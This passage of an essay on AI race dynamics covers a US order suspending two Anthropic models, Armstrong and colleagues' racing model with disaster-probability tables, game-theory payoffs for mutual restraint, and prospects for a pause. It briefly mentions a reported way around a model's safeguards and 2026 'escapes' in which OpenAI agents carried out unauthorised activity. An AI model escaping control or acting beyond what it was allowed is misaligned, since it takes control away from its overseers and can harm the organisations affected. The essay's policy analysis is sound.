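The US government had moved much faster against a single company, Anthropic. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

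The order did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that month to partners the administration had approved.

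The American government used export controls, a power it already had, so it might not have to wait for Congress if it wanted to stop a laboratory. But the case raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model. The order covered the use of two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. It worked because an American company obeyed American officials, who have no such power over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

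The speed also had a drawback. Officials shut down a major product on evidence that the company considered thin, then reversed the decision in less than three weeks. This was embarrassing, but the shutdown was much easier to undo than an airstrike on a foreign data centre would be.

### Why competitors take risks they would rather avoid

Amodei and Altman keep building AI even though both say the industry should slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this can happen.

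In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

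A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

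Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. In that case, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
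| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't predictions about real companies. The direction of the effects is more useful. Less hostility makes the race safer, and so do fewer teams, in most circumstances. Merging projects would help for that reason.

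In the model, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Inspections can still help governments, because the teams in the model have no way to make an agreement and use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped give a government a reason to stop as well. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

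The model also provides the best support for Bessent's argument. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is far ahead can be more careful. However, an American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, perhaps a few weeks behind, and keeping chips from China doesn't widen that gap.

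### When restraint pays

A smaller example shows how a government's decision to race depends on both its fear of AI and its trust in its rival. The payoffs are invented and don't come from Armstrong and colleagues. Two governments each value winning the race at 100, mutual restraint at 50, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If both race, they are equally likely to win. Racing by one or both causes a catastrophe with probability *p*.

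| Expected payoff | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 50 | −1,000*p* |
| Racing | 100 − 1,100*p* | 50 − 1,050*p* |

If the other government restrains itself, racing is worth less than restraint once *p* is above 50/1,100, or about 4.5%. If the other government races, racing is always better, because the danger is the same either way and a government that joins in has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe happens.

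Below 4.5%, racing is the better choice whatever the other government does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing. Inspections cannot solve it by themselves, because a government that was certain its rival had stopped would still prefer to race.

When *p* is above 4.5%, each government prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A government should then stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is greater than (1 − *p*)/(21*p*).

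| Believed chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the other side will stop |
|---|---|
| 1% | No confidence is enough |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% |

At 5%, a government would need very good inspections to be confident enough to stop. At 20%, it could stop even if it thought the other side would probably cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* likewise argues, in general terms, that verification could be "far from perfect" because the dangers of a race are so great. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also see self-interest as a possible route to a moratorium.

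The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a government fears losing enough to rate it at −500 instead of 0, the confidence it needs at a 10% risk rises from 43% to 82%. Warnings about Chinese domination therefore make a deal harder to reach, even among people who take the danger seriously. If the government instead rates extinction at −10,000, the 4.5% threshold falls to about 0.5%.

The assumption that a second racer adds no danger matters even more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually add danger because everyone takes fewer precautions. Suppose two racers create a 20% chance of catastrophe. If one could lower that to less than 16% by dropping out, it would do better to drop out, even though the other would win. That is the best argument for a unilateral pause, but it works only if the remaining racer would use the extra time to be careful.

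### What could change leaders' minds

Leaders could prefer a deal even if they thought catastrophe unlikely. A president who put the risk at 10% or more, as 38% of surveyed AI researchers did, would be well above the threshold in the example. Trump's description of the technology as "almost completely good" suggests that he is far below it.

A scientific consensus might help, but there isn't one, and climate change shows that a consensus may not be enough. Most governments have accepted the science for decades and still done less than their scientists advised. The comparison has limits, because climate scientists do not expect warming to kill everyone and leaders can leave much of the damage to their successors, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the leaders too. Defence officials may also be easier to convince than voters, since they already spend heavily on threats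 they consider unlikely.

Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Meta is still in the race, however, and the support of one House member is far short of a majority.

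A serious accident might persuade more people to support a halt than an essay would. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The escapes of 2026 were a mild test of this idea. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and the American response was a few short pauses, an alert channel and a voluntary accord. The company treated the escapes as security faults, repaired them and carried on. An accident changes the case for a halt only if leaders think it reveals a problem that engineers can't fix quickly.

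A worse accident could also have the opposite effect. If a Chinese model caused it, many Americans might conclude that the United States had to win because China was careless, and Chinese officials could draw the same lesson from an American disaster. Hostility would rise, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The incident channel might then be valuable, because each government could quickly tell the other what had gone wrong before either decided it was under attack.
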